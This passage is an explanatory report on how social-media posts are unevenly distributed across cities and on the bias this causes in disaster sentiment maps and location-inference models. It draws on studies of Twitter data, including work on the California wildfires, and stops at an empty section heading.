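# Uneven social-media data across cities, and whether learned embeddings can reduce the resulting bias

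## What does it mean for a city to be under-represented in social-media data?

A city is under-represented in a social-media dataset when its posts are too few, or come from too narrow a part of its population, to support the conclusions analysts draw from them. Researchers and emergency agencies collect public posts from platforms such as X (formerly Twitter) to learn how people in different places experience a disaster. These posts arrive quickly and are cheap to collect, but they come only from people who have an account and choose to post, and some cities produce far more of them than others.

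The January 2025 wildfires in Southern California provide an example. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Is Visible*, used posts on X to estimate and map sentiment (whether a post is negative, neutral or positive) in 29 Californian communities. Their score for a city is the number of positive posts minus the number of negative posts, divided by the sum of the two, so it runs from −1 to +1. In the original sample for Riverside, an urban centre in the study, 25% of posts were positive and 41.67% were negative. The smallest sample that gives these percentages is twelve posts, with three positive, five negative and four neutral.

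A city with those twelve posts scores (3 − 5) / (3 + 5) = −0.25. A city with 3,000 posts in the same proportions also scores −0.25, so both cities get the same colour on a map. If an annotator changes one label from negative to positive, the first city's score rises to 0, while the second's rises only to −0.249. Ma and colleagues warn that a sentiment map on its own can make a city with little online activity look equivalent to one with hundreds or thousands of posts.

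### From a resident to a colour on the map

A city's residents appear on such a map only if they have an account, a charged phone and a connection, and want to write in public at a bad moment. These people select themselves, so they are not a random sample of the population.

Researchers then collect posts by keyword. For the wildfires, Ma and colleagues searched Brandwatch, a commercial supplier of social-media data, for five terms: "wildfire", "bushfire", "California fire", "CAfire" and "CALfire". All five are English, and none names a particular fire. If a resident wrote that the Eaton fire had reached the end of the street, or wrote in Spanish, the search would miss the post unless it also contained one of the five terms.

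Analysts must assign each post that survives the search to a geographic unit, the area for which they report results. The best clue is a geotag, a location that the user attaches to the post. According to X's *geo guidelines*, users must opt in to geotagging, and the tag identifies a place and sometimes adds exact coordinates. Even a geotag is ambiguous, because a post tagged with a place may be about that place and not sent from it, according to *Geo Objects*, an X reference page for developers. When a post had no geotag, Ma and colleagues used a language model to infer the location from the text and, where necessary, relied on the location in the user's profile. These clues can conflict if, for example, someone who has fled Altadena for a cousin's house in San Diego writes about Altadena, tags the post with San Diego and has a profile that lists Los Angeles.

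Researchers must also choose what counts as a city. The US Census Bureau distinguishes legal units, such as counties and incorporated places, from statistical units, such as census tracts and "census designated places". According to Census Reporter, a website for finding census data, census designated places cover unincorporated areas that people nearby commonly recognise as communities. In the wildfire study, a "city" is any census place, whether incorporated or census designated. Place boundaries can cut through tracts and cross county lines, and every state has some territory that lies outside any place, so a table of cities leaves out the people who live there, however much they post.

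Data processing can remove a large share of posts. The raw Californian collection held 131,268 posts, and 28,267 remained after the researchers inferred locations, removed duplicates, cleaned the data and kept only posts they could match with movement data for the same city and date.

Two trained annotators then read 2,000 posts for each disaster and marked each post as negative (mostly fear, grief or anger), positive (support, gratitude or solidarity) or neutral (factual or without feeling). In *Bridging the Urban Divide*, an earlier version of the study, Ma, Kamili and colleagues (2026) report that the annotators' agreement was 0.763, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model labelled a larger set of posts, and the researchers treated those labels as noisy. Human labels are scarce. Even if the 2,000 for each disaster were divided equally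 among 29 cities, each city would have only about 69, and posts are not evenly distributed across cities.

The labelled posts are the training data for a model that predicts sentiment. A text encoder, a neural network already trained on other text, turns each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the post. Similar posts get similar embeddings. The model's classifier then turns the embedding into three probabilities, one per sentiment. In the wildfire study, the classifier also receives figures on local movement. Training adjusts the classifier to lower a penalty, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

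Researchers test the model on labelled posts that they kept out of training, and a common score is macro-F1. For each class, such as "negative", precision P is the share of posts the model assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall R is the share of posts belonging to the class that the model found. Their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), is high only when both are high. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) defines macro-F1 as the plain average of F1 over the classes. Another formula has the same name, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) recommends the plain average because the other formula can give a heavily biased classifier a misleadingly high score.

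Suppose that 70% of posts are neutral and a model labels every post neutral. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for neutral and 0 for the other two classes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.27. Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight, but when researchers compute it over the test posts of all cities together, a city with only a handful of posts has little effect on the score.

Finally, the trained model predicts a sentiment for every collected post, including the many no human has read. The analyst then combines each city's predictions into one score and one colour.

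### Three different shortages

A city can be "under-represented" in at least three ways, which call for different remedies. A hypothetical region of one million people, with three cities and 6,000 posts, illustrates the differences. In each city, a quarter of the residents live in districts under an evacuation order.

| City | Residents | Posts | Posts per 1,000 residents | Coverage ratio | Share of posts by evacuated residents | Problem |
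|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 2,000 | 12 | 6 | 1.0 | 25% | Few posts in absolute terms |
| Brenton | 499,000 | 1,497 | 3 | 0.5 | 25% | Few posts per resident |
| Colby | 499,000 | 4,491 | 9 | 1.5 | 5% | Posts from an unrepresentative part of the residents |

The coverage ratio is a city's share of the posts divided by its share of the population. A ratio below 1 means the city is under-represented relative to its population. Brenton has 24.95% of the posts and 49.9% of the people, so its ratio is 0.5.

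Suppose 80% of posts by evacuated residents are negative, compared with 20% of posts by everyone else. If every resident of a city posted once, 35% of the posts would be negative (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%), which is the figure an analyst wants to recover.

Ashby has as many posts as its population would predict, and the people who wrote them are representative of its residents. But an estimate from twelve posts has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a result of 20% or 50% would be unremarkable. This noise creates patterns on a map. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) uses county data to show that places with few measurements are over-represented among the very high and very low values, even when the true values are unrelated to sample size. Pulling the noisy estimates towards the average has the opposite effect, making places with few measurements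 look too uniform.

Brenton's own estimate of 35%, give or take 1.2 points, is sound. The harm comes from pooling the region, because an average over all 6,000 posts gives a resident of Brenton a third of the weight of a resident of Colby. A coverage ratio is also relative, so halving the posts in every city would leave all three ratios unchanged. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026), a study of mobile-phone data in Mexico, instead uses an absolute measure called population coverage, which is the number of users divided by the number of residents in the census. It defines coverage bias as one minus that figure. Counting users rather than posts also prevents a single busy newsroom from dominating a city's count.

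Colby ranks best on every measure of data volume but has the worst estimate. Evacuated residents wrote only 5% of its posts, so the expected share of negative posts is 23%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. More posts from the same mix of people would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

The literature does not always distinguish these cases. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for finding and repairing the problem, says that representation bias happens when training data under-represent part of the target population and the model then generalises poorly to it. The definition goes back to *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), which adds that the bias can occur even when the sample mirrors the population exactly. For example, a model is likely to be less robust for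 a group that makes up 5% of the population and supplies 5% of the examples. By that definition, Ashby has representation bias despite its perfect coverage ratio. It seems clearer to reserve the term for a mismatch between a population's share of the data and its share of the world, and to call Ashby's problem a shortage of data.

In their survey, Shahbazi and colleagues describe two measures that can be applied to the invented region. The representation rate compares group sizes directly and requires the smaller to be at least some fraction of the larger. With a threshold of 0.8, Ashby would need nearly 3,600 posts from its 2,000 residents to pass when compared with Colby. The survey notes that where groups differ in size, a dataset cannot both follow the population and fully satisfy this measure. Data coverage requires only that each group exceed a minimum count, for which the survey cites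 rules of thumb of around 30, or between 20 and 50. Ashby fails this test with twelve posts, while Brenton and Colby pass. Colby's evacuated residents, taken separately, also pass with about 225 posts. Applied in this way, neither measure would identify the city with the most misleading estimate.

The survey separates three causes of under-representation: skew in the underlying population (Ashby is small), selection by the researcher, and self-selection by the participants. The last two are hard to tell apart in social-media posts, which are "found data", the survey's term for data that analysts did not design and can hardly control. Brenton's residents may post less than Colby's, or they may post just as much but in words that the keyword search misses, and the collected posts alone don't show which.

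### Two meanings of "representation"

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find that "representative" has several meanings even when it describes only who is in a dataset. It may mean typical, proportionate to the population, broad in coverage, or inclusive. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) uses "miniature" for data that reproduce a population on a small scale. According to Chasalow and Levy, these meanings share the idea that one thing can stand for another, as a sample stands for a population.

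In machine learning, a representation is also a vector, a list of numbers that a model learns and uses in place of the original object. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of word embeddings, which map English words to vectors that can serve as inputs for other tasks. The embedding of a post is a representation in this sense, and so is a city embedding, which represents a whole city. Ma and colleagues learn city embeddings from census and hazard data.

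A city can have an embedding without being represented in the social-media data. Ma and colleagues computed embeddings for 938 Californian cities but had usable posts from only 29, so the other 909 have no posts in the final dataset. Their embeddings encode information such as household income, rents and wildfire risk, but nothing that residents wrote about the fires.

This is why a better embedding does not necessarily make a dataset more representative. It can help a model interpret the posts it receives more accurately. Suppose Colby had a flawless classifier, one that gave every post the label a careful annotator would choose. It would label 23% of the city's posts negative, which is correct for the posts but 12 points too low for the residents. The error arose before the model received any posts, when evacuated people did not post or the search did not find their posts.

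Ashby has more to gain. If the model misinterprets some of its twelve posts because it has seen too few like them, training it on labelled posts from similar towns may correct those errors, and each correction matters more with so few posts. But the data would still consist of twelve posts by at most twelve people. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can supplement thin local data with evidence from related cities, but cannot recover the views of residents missing from the platform or the collection, or make the dataset representative of everyone the disaster affected.

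## How uneven is the data across places, and why?

In 2013, residents of big American cities were several times more likely than rural residents to appear in a collection of tweets. Hecht and Stephens (2014), in *A Tale of Cities*, measured the gap with 56.7 million tweets that carried coordinates, posted by 1.6 million users over 25 days in August and September of that year. They also used 52 million photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and 11.1 million check-ins from Foursquare, an app for announcing one's arrival at a bar, shop or other venue. They grouped the data by county, and a federal classification sorts US counties into six classes. The headline figures compare the two extremes, which are the cores of large metropolitan areas and the counties outside any metropolitan or smaller urban region.

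Hecht and Stephens assigned users to home counties because simply counting coordinates would credit a San Franciscan's holiday tweets from Yosemite to the residents of a rural county. They used two rules. Under the plurality rule, users belong to the one county from which they posted most, so someone who lives in two places gets only one home. Under the ten-day rule, users are local to any county from which they posted at least twice, ten or more days apart. This rule drops people who post only once and can give a frequent traveller several homes.

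| Amount per resident in core urban counties, as a multiple of entirely rural ones | Plurality rule | Ten-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| All tweets ever posted by those users | 5.3 | – |
| Foursquare users | 24.4 | 8.7 |
| Foursquare check-ins | 23.1 | 18.4 |
| Flickr photos | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The average urban user had also posted about 1.5 times as many tweets as the average rural user (5.3 divided by 3.5). The figure of 5.3 covers each account's whole history, including tweets without coordinates, so the urban skew may extend beyond geotagged posts. However, the sample includes only users who geotagged at least one tweet.

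The Foursquare ratio depends heavily on the rule for deciding who counts as a local. Hecht and Stephens suggest that it falls from 24.4 to 8.7 because heavy users check in when they travel, and two visits to the same rural county, at least ten days apart, make them locals there. The ratio for check-ins falls much less, which fits that explanation, since each such visitor adds one person to the rural count but few check-ins. Under either rule, Foursquare was hardly used in the countryside, perhaps because there were few venues to check in at.

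Tourists obscured the gap between urban and rural counties on Flickr. The number of users per resident had no significant relation to how urban a county was, and nine of the ten counties with the most users per resident contained a national park or a similar attraction. When users were assigned to counties by coordinates alone, San Juan County in Colorado, which has a scenic highway and very few people, had 1.19 Flickr users for every resident. A county can therefore have more users than residents even if almost none of its own residents appear in the data.

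### A test of whether users follow the population

County averages can hide differences between neighbourhoods. In *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets*, Malik, Lamba and colleagues (2015) counted Twitter users in each of 215,795 census block groups, which are subdivisions of census tracts. They collected 144.9 million tweets with coordinates, posted between April and July 2013 in the 48 contiguous US states and Washington, DC. They assigned each of the 2.6 million users to the block group from which that user tweeted most, breaking ties at random.

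If these users were a random draw from the population, the number of users U in a block group would be a constant share α of its population P, apart from noise. Taking logarithms turns U = αP into

log U = log α + β log P, with β = 1.

A fitted slope β far from 1 is therefore evidence against a random draw. As a check, Malik and colleagues applied the method to the number of men, who make up about half the residents almost everywhere. The slope was between 0.998 and 0.999, and population explained 97.5% of the variation. For the number of users who geotag, the slope was 0.49, and population explained 11% of the variation.

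A slope of 0.49 means that a block group with twice the population has only about 1.4 times the users. Visitors probably account for part of this. The Las Vegas Strip had more users tweeting from it (28,280) than any other block group, and Los Angeles International Airport was second (23,100). Even after Malik and colleagues assigned each user a home, 509 block groups had more users than residents. Such places have many users but few residents, which pulls the slope down. The assignment rule also can't identify foreign tourists, because the collection left out their tweets from home.

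Malik and colleagues fitted a second model to find out what does predict the number of geotagging users. It included each block group's income, location and make-up by age and ethnicity, and accounted for neighbouring areas being similar. Block groups with more young adults, more Asian, Black or Hispanic residents, or a higher median income had more geotagging users, as did those further east or near a coast. Block groups with more rural residents had fewer.

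Among these groups, young adults had the strongest association with the number of users. With everything else equal, doubling the number of residents aged 18 to 29 was associated with about 31% more users. Doubling the number of Asian, Black or Hispanic residents was associated with about 8%, 3% and 1% more users respectively, and doubling the number of rural residents with about 4% fewer. These percentages are calculated from the fitted coefficients. Because the model uses logarithms on both sides, the coefficient of 0.39 for young adults means that 1% more young adults is associated with 0.39% more users, not the 39% given in the paper's text.

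Population lost its significance in the second model, which is less surprising given that the model also includes the number of residents in each of five age groups, and these together nearly add up to the population. The results also describe places, not the individuals who tweet from them, so the unexpected positive coefficient for residents over 65 does not necessarily mean that people of that age geotag their tweets.

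### More posts in total, fewer per resident

During a disaster, people also write about places they are not in. In *Spatial biases in crowdsourced data*, Fan, Esparza and colleagues (2020) counted tweets that named any of 84 districts in Houston during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, or any of 57 cities in North Carolina during Hurricane Florence in 2018, whether or not the tweets came from the place they named. They used tweets whose geotag or author's profile pointed to the affected area.

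The fitted power law was y = cx^β, where x is an area's population, y is the number of tweets that name it and c is a constant. For all tweets, the exponent β was 0.86 in Houston and 0.93 in North Carolina. For original tweets, meaning those that are not retweets, replies or quotes, it was 0.67 in Houston and 0.78 in North Carolina.

An exponent between 0 and 1 means that the total rises more slowly than population. Dividing by x gives the number of tweets per resident, cx^(β−1), which falls as population grows because β − 1 is negative. With an exponent of 0.86, a district of 50,000 people gets about 7.2 times as many tweets as a district of 5,000, but only 0.72 times as many per resident. For original tweets in Houston, the figures are 4.7 and 0.47. Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is biased towards populous areas. This is true of the totals an emergency manager would see on a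 screen, but the smaller places had higher coverage ratios.

This may not contradict the urban advantage per resident that Hecht and Stephens found, because a populous area is not the same as an urban one. All 84 Houston districts belong to one big city, and the North Carolina sample consists of cities and towns, the smallest with 112 residents, so neither includes the open countryside. Malik and colleagues found both patterns: the slope for population is below 1, and a larger rural population predicts fewer users.

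The studies also differ in whether they count tweets sent from a place or tweets that name it. Residents of a small coastal town may tweet very little while thousands of other people tweet its name as a hurricane approaches, and residents of a large Houston district may write "Houston" instead of the district's name. Fan and colleagues also removed areas with too few geotagged tweets, which may have excluded the small places with the fewest tweets and flattened the curve.

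Fan and colleagues also report that attention did not depend on income, education, language, unemployment or the share of minority residents. Their evidence is weak. They compared averages between areas with more than 300 tweets and areas with fewer. In North Carolina, median income averaged about $72,000 in the cities with more tweets and $56,000 in the others. That gap is wide, but it was not statistically significant with only 57 cities.

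### Who has an account, and who posts about a disaster

Differences in who uses a platform explain some of the gap between places. *Quantifying societal emotional resilience to natural disasters from geo-located social media content* (2022) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 84% of American adults aged 18 to 29 used social media in 2021, compared with 45% of those over 65. The drop was proportionally steeper for Twitter alone, from 45% of people aged 18 to 24 to 14% of those over 50, according to older Pew figures cited in *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police* (2020). Rural Americans tend to be older and poorer, as Hecht and Stephens point out, so a platform that appeals mainly to the young will have fewer users in rural places.

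The evidence on race is less consistent. In the older Pew figures, similar shares of White (24%), Black (26%) and Hispanic (20%) Americans used Twitter. *Who Makes Trends?* (2017) used face-analysis software to infer the race and age of 1.7 million US users. Relative to the population, it found about four times as many Asian users as expected and too few middle-aged and older users, though software errors could distort these counts.

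Disaster posts show a different pattern. According to Ma and colleagues, *Investigation of social media representation bias in disasters* (Chen, He and Zhou, 2022) found that White users were over-represented in disaster-related discussion on Twitter and that Hispanic and Black people were significantly under-represented, by amounts that varied between regions. Ma and colleagues also cite Mavrodieva and Shaw (2021), who observed that elderly people face significant barriers to taking part online.

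During Hurricane Harvey, by contrast, the share of households that asked for rescue on Twitter was higher in block groups with more Black residents, more elderly residents and lower incomes, according to *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021). Greater need may explain this, since requests also rose with rainfall and fell with elevation. The analysis covered only block groups with at least one request, so it can't show how many communities needed help but sent no requests.

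These findings can all be true, because having an account, tagging a location, discussing a disaster and calling for rescue are different things. A correction based on who has an account may therefore be wrong for a dataset of rescue requests.

Different groups are missing outside the United States. According to Malik and colleagues, Longley, Adnan and Lansley (2015) inferred the gender, age and ethnicity of users in Greater London from their names and compared the results with the 2011 census. Young men and White British people were over-represented, while middle-aged and older women and people with South Asian, West Indian and Chinese backgrounds were under-represented. *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* (2025) reports that X is by far the largest source of digital language data in New Zealand, although it represents only 15.2% of the country.

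### How a collection loses posts

Residents who do post can still be missing from the dataset, because researchers who rely on geotags lose nearly all tweets. Estimates of the share of tweets with exact coordinates range from under 0.42% (cited by Fan and colleagues) to 1–3% (cited by Hecht and Stephens).

The few Twitter users who geotag also differ from other users. In *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015) compared geotagging users in the ten largest US metropolitan areas with users there who named a city in their profile. Judging by their first names, the geotagging users were about two years younger on average and slightly more likely to be women.

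Geotags also record where people tweet, which may not be where they live. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein found that Manhattan had more than its share of the New York area's users and Brooklyn had less, possibly because people from outlying counties tweet from work or on a night out. About 14% of the users would have had to be in a different county to match the census. *Bumps and bruises in the digital skins of cities* (Robertson and Feick, 2015) found that geotagged photos were unevenly distributed between and within US cities.

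Researchers who want more than this small share must infer locations from other clues, which work better for some people than for others. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein found that guesses from tweet text were significantly more accurate for men and for older people, and most accurate for men over 40. People who write more are also easier to locate. City names in profiles matched the coordinates in the overwhelming majority of cases, but a search for standard names misses users who write "ATL" for Atlanta or "Pixburgh" for Pittsburgh.

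Small places may also have their posts counted toward a nearby big city. If a resident of Altadena gives "Los Angeles" as her location, a method that falls back on the profile, as Ma and colleagues' does, may add her posts to Los Angeles's total.

The choice of keywords can favour some places over others. In the earlier version of their study, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search may miss posts in non-standard or community-specific language, or in terms that emerge during the crisis. Their searches also differed in breadth, as the Florida search included the single word "hurricane" and the misspelling "hurricane helen", while the Californian search did not include "fire" on its own. After cleaning, 40,880 posts remained for Florida, more than for California, but these totals do not show which state's residents posted more.

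Fan and colleagues matched tweets to Houston districts by name, abbreviation, main buildings and key roads, so a district with a well-known shopping mall has more chances to be matched to a tweet.

Language filters can remove whole communities. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein dropped every user who wrote more than 10% of their tweets in a language other than English, which in Miami or Los Angeles presumably excludes many bilingual residents. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026), a study of Bluesky, kept only reposts of English-language posts. Such filters may suit a study of English usage or online attention, but a city map based on the same data would have gaps wherever people write in other languages.

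Other filters remove posts for reasons unrelated to their content. Ma and colleagues needed movement data to match each post, and they discarded travel flows between two areas with fewer than five recorded trips. A quiet town could therefore lose its posts because too few phones moved through it, and phone data also have geographic biases. Excluding less active users can change the findings too. When Malik and colleagues counted only users with at least ten tweets, the coastal effect was no longer significant.

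Outages can keep residents from posting or interrupt data collection. Ma and colleagues note that Hurricane Helene cut power to more than 224,000 customers in Jacksonville and more than 45,000 in Ocala.

*Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* excluded five dates between February and May 2026 because collection was interrupted or the data were incomplete. All five were Saturdays, so the gaps could bias any measure that differs between weekdays and weekends. In a fast-moving fire, a one-day gap could remove most of the posts from a town threatened only that day.

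### Changes at X and the move to other platforms

The ratios from 2013 describe a platform that has since changed its owner, its name and its terms. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, researchers could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free, along with location data, according to *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of dialects in New Zealand. In 2023 the company cut its free allowance from 500,000 tweets a month to 1,500, as Smith, Gould and Manley report in *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (2025). (The two starting figures probably refer to different kinds of account.)

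By 2024, one million tweets a month cost $5,000, with larger amounts negotiable. At that rate, the 11 million tweets in one earlier urban study would cost $55,000, and the 275 million in another would cost nearly $1.4 million.

Smith and colleagues examined 1,409 papers that used social media for urban research. Twitter supplied data for 35.7% of them and Weibo, a Chinese platform, for 15.5%. Publications based on Twitter data fell markedly from 2022, while Weibo's share grew. The cause is unclear because both access to Twitter and interest in it were declining. These figures don't measure where users live, but a shift from Twitter to Weibo also shifts researchers' attention towards Chinese cities.

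Bluesky and Mastodon (a network of independently run servers) make their data freely available but have far fewer users. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) cites a Reuters Institute finding that such rivals reach no more than 2% of people worldwide for news. The paper adds that users choose which platform to join, so each platform's users are somewhat alike.

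Data from Japan show the difference in scale between X and Mastodon. *Comparing User Activity on X and Mastodon* (2025) collected 125.7 million posts from a 1% sample of Japanese-language tweets over about seven weeks in 2023. The country's largest Mastodon server yielded about one million posts in the same period. If researchers could geolocate 1% of those, they would have about 10,000 posts for the whole of Japan.

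Users also switch platforms at different times in different countries. *A Blue Start* (2025) reports a spike in new Bluesky accounts when Brazil banned X on 30 August 2024. Bluesky data from the following weeks may therefore contain a surge of posts from Brazilian cities that is unrelated to local events, while posts from the same cities may disappear from X data.

It is uncertain whether rural America is covered better or worse now than in 2013, because none of these works repeats the county-by-county comparison for X since 2022 or makes one for Bluesky. Smaller samples hurt small places most, even if every coverage ratio stays the same. If a team can afford only a tenth of the posts it once collected and draws them at random, a city with 3,000 posts keeps about 300, while a town with 12 keeps about one on average and has a 28% chance of disappearing from the data.

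## How does uneven data distort models and their predictions?

A model trained on posts from many cities tends to fit the cities with the most posts best, because training lowers the average penalty over all posts and each post counts equally. If city c supplies n_c of the N training posts, and L_c is the model's average penalty on that city's posts, training minimises

L = Σ (n_c / N) × L_c.

A city with 90% of the posts therefore has 90% of the weight, whatever its share of the population.

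Suppose that city A supplies 900 labelled posts and city B supplies 100, and that every post contains the phrase "still here". In A, most people write it to say that they are safe, and annotators mark 20% of the posts negative. In B, where the roads are blocked, most people write it to say that nobody has come for them, and 80% of the posts are negative. If the model receives the phrase but not the city, it has to give all 1,000 posts the same probability p of being negative. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Since 180 of A's posts and 80 of B's are negative, the total is

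−260 log p − 740 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 260 / 1,000, or 26%. That is 6 points too high for A and 54 points too low for B.

Collecting ten times as many posts in the same proportions would leave the model's estimate at 26%. Giving the two cities equal weight would move it to 50%, which is 30 points wrong in both. The imbalance determines which city has the larger error, but the error arises because the phrase means different things in the two cities and the model can't tell which city a post comes from. If people in both cities used the phrase the same way, the imbalance would do no harm, and A's 900 examples would improve predictions for B.

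A model that also receives the name of the city can make a separate estimate for each city, but B's estimate then depends only on B's posts. Most phrases are also much rarer than in this example. If "still here" occurs in one post in fifty, A has 18 uses and B has two. With two uses, the estimated negative share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and if the true share is 80%, there is a 4% chance that the estimate is 0%. B's separate estimate is therefore mostly noise, while an estimate based on both cities' posts is stable but mostly describes A.

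### Why the overall score looks acceptable

With p at 26%, the model labels every post "not negative". It correctly labels 80% of A's posts and 20% of B's, for an overall accuracy of 74%. A model given the correct share for each city would score 80% in both. Its overall accuracy would be only 6 points higher than the first model's, but its accuracy in B would be 60 points higher. A map based on the first model's labels would show no negative posts in B, although 80% of the posts there are negative.

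Checking the model's probabilities would not reveal the problem either. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 26% of the posts it gives a 26% chance of being negative should be negative. The pooled model is perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 posts together, but 20% of the posts in A and 80% of those in B are negative, so it is slightly off in A and badly calibrated in B.

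Researchers who infer where Twitter users live have run into the same difficulty. Mourad, Scholer and colleagues (2019), in *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation*, compared fifteen models and two simple baselines on ten measures, and found that different measures can lead to contradictory conclusions about which model is better. Because the standard accuracy measures favour densely populated places, they recommend reporting two kinds of average. A micro average counts every user equally, and a macro average counts every place equally. In the two-city example, the micro average is 74% and the macro average is 50%. (Macro-F1 is a macro average over sentiments, not over places.)

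Scoring each city separately requires enough labelled test posts in each. Lwowski, Rad and Rios (2022), in *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers*, did this for 15 large US cities. They trained five kinds of classifier on a general collection of 14,100 labelled tweets, then tested them on 906 to 1,002 tweets per city about Covid-19 from early 2020. The average F1 score ranged from 0.588 in Houston to 0.715 in Detroit. Random guessing scored almost the same in both cities (0.348 and 0.367), so the gap has little to do with how common offensive tweets are in each.

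Local topics and spellings explain part of the variation. In cities near the Mexican border, the classifiers often missed racist tweets that described migrants as a "horde". In New Orleans, Philadelphia and Memphis, they missed swear words with altered spellings. The classifiers also had a higher false-alarm rate on tweets that a dialect tool identified as African American English (15.4%, against 9.2% for Standard American English). But a city's false-alarm rate had almost no correlation with its share of Black residents, so a city's demographics may be a poor guide to how well a model works there.

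These classifiers are old, the most recent being BERT, a language model from 2018, but measuring differences in accuracy between cities is still difficult. With more than 900 test tweets per city, Lwowski and colleagues calculated that a difference had to be about 5 points to be detectable. For a city with twelve labelled posts, the standard error alone is 12.5 points if the true accuracy is 75%. Researchers are therefore least able to detect a model's failures in the cities with the least data, where it is most likely to fail.

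### An experiment on the cause

Either the data or the algorithm could cause a gap between cities. Johnson, McMahon and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two in *The Effect of Population and “Structural” Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms*. They changed the mix of urban and rural data used to train two existing programs that infer locations on Twitter, then measured the results for each group.

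The text-based locator estimates the location of a single tweet. For each word in its training data, it maps where tweets containing that word come from, using overlapping bell-shaped distributions. It does the same for the time zone, language and location in the user's profile. To place a new tweet, it combines the maps for everything the tweet contains and picks the most probable area.

The network-based locator estimates users' locations from those of their contacts. It counts two users as contacts if each has mentioned the other in a tweet. Starting from users whose locations are known, it places each of their unlocated contacts at the median position of that person's located contacts, and repeats this five times.

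Johnson and colleagues trained the text-based locator on sets of 30,000 tweets drawn from 51.2 million geotagged tweets sent in October 2014. For the network-based locator, they drew 24,000 users at a time from about 113,000 with a usable location in their profiles. "Urban" means the two most urban of the six federal classes of county, and "rural" means the two most rural. Precision is the share of predictions within 100 km of the true location, and recall is the share of tweets or users for which the program predicts any location.

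| Locator and training data | Urban precision | Rural precision | Overall precision | Rural recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, typical sample (63.8% urban, 9.0% rural) | 23.0% | 9.9% | 20.6% | about 100% |
| Text, balanced to the census (55.3% urban, 15.0% rural) | 22.1% | 10.5% | 20.4% | about 100% |
| Text, urban only | 27.6% | 4.9% | 19.5% | about 100% |
| Text, rural only | 5.0% | 17.9% | 6.8% | about 100% |
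| Network, typical sample (75.0% urban, 5.2% rural) | 25.7% | 20.6% | 25.0% | 8.1% |
| Network, balanced to the census (55.3% urban, 15.0% rural) | 20.6% | 39.2% | 22.2% | 9.5% |
| Network, urban only | 27.0% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 9.0% |
| Network, rural only (smaller training set) | 1.0% | 59.2% | 3.8% | 8.4% |

With a typical sample, both locators were less accurate for rural America. The gap was much wider for the text-based locator, which was 2.3 times as likely to place an urban tweet correctly as a rural one. The pattern was similar when the researchers changed the distance threshold to 20, 50, 200 or 500 km, or required the correct county.

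Balancing the training data raised the text-based locator's rural precision by only 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Training only on rural tweets had a large effect, but even with 30,000 of them, rural precision was just 17.9%. In the typical sample, the locator trained on about 19,000 urban tweets and reached 23.0% precision for urban tweets. A shortage of rural examples therefore cannot explain the whole gap between urban and rural precision. Enlarging the training sets to as much as twice their size did not close the gap either.

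Balancing nearly doubled the network-based locator's rural precision, from 20.6% to 39.2%, well above its urban precision. But the balanced version could give a location for only 9.5% of rural users. Multiplying precision by recall, the share of users given a location, shows that the number placed correctly rose from about 17 to 37 per 1,000 rural users and fell from about 34 to 26 per 1,000 urban users. Balancing reversed the gap between the groups, but the locator still placed fewer than 5% of either group correctly.

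### Population bias and structural bias

Johnson and colleagues attribute error gaps between groups to two kinds of bias. Population bias comes from who is in the data, and changing the mix of training data can reduce it. Structural bias comes from the design of the algorithm and remains even when all the training data comes from the affected group. In their results, the network-based locator suffered mainly from population bias, and the text-based locator also had a large structural bias.

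Three causes have been suggested for the structural bias, but they were not tested separately. One is that words used across the country point towards cities because most tweets containing them come from there. This may explain why balancing the data had so little effect, but it can't explain the result of training on rural tweets alone, which included no urban tweets.

Another possible cause is that text-based locators often assume words are informative over a fixed distance. The name of a high-school mascot identifies a small area in a city and a much larger one in the countryside, where school districts are bigger. A locator that uses one distance for both will waste some of the evidence in rural tweets.

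The third possibility is that rural tweets contain less evidence of location. The most urban tweets had 25% more words per tweet that a program could link to a geographical article on Wikipedia. It is debatable whether this counts as structural bias, because a better design could not recover place names that are missing from the tweets. The experiment measures whatever disparity remains after a change in the training data, and some of that may come from the difficulty of the task itself.

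The network-based locator probably responded better to balancing because its errors are more local. In the network, 90% of the links between users with known locations joined people in the same class of county, so adding rural users mostly helps their rural contacts. Urban precision still fell by 5 points after balancing, presumably because the training set's size was fixed and the extra rural users replaced urban ones.

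Serving rural users better also lowered overall precision. Balancing reduced it by 2.8 points for the network-based locator. The text-based locator reached its highest overall precision, 21.0%, with a quarter of the rural training data removed. That version's precision was 23.5% for urban tweets and 6.8% for rural ones. Its gain over the typical sample was only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, but a developer choosing by overall precision would still pick a version that is worse for rural users.

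The two programs for inferring location date from 2013 and 2014, and newer methods may have different gaps. When researchers use such a program, its errors compound the loss of small-town posts that already occurs during collection.

### Associations attached to place names

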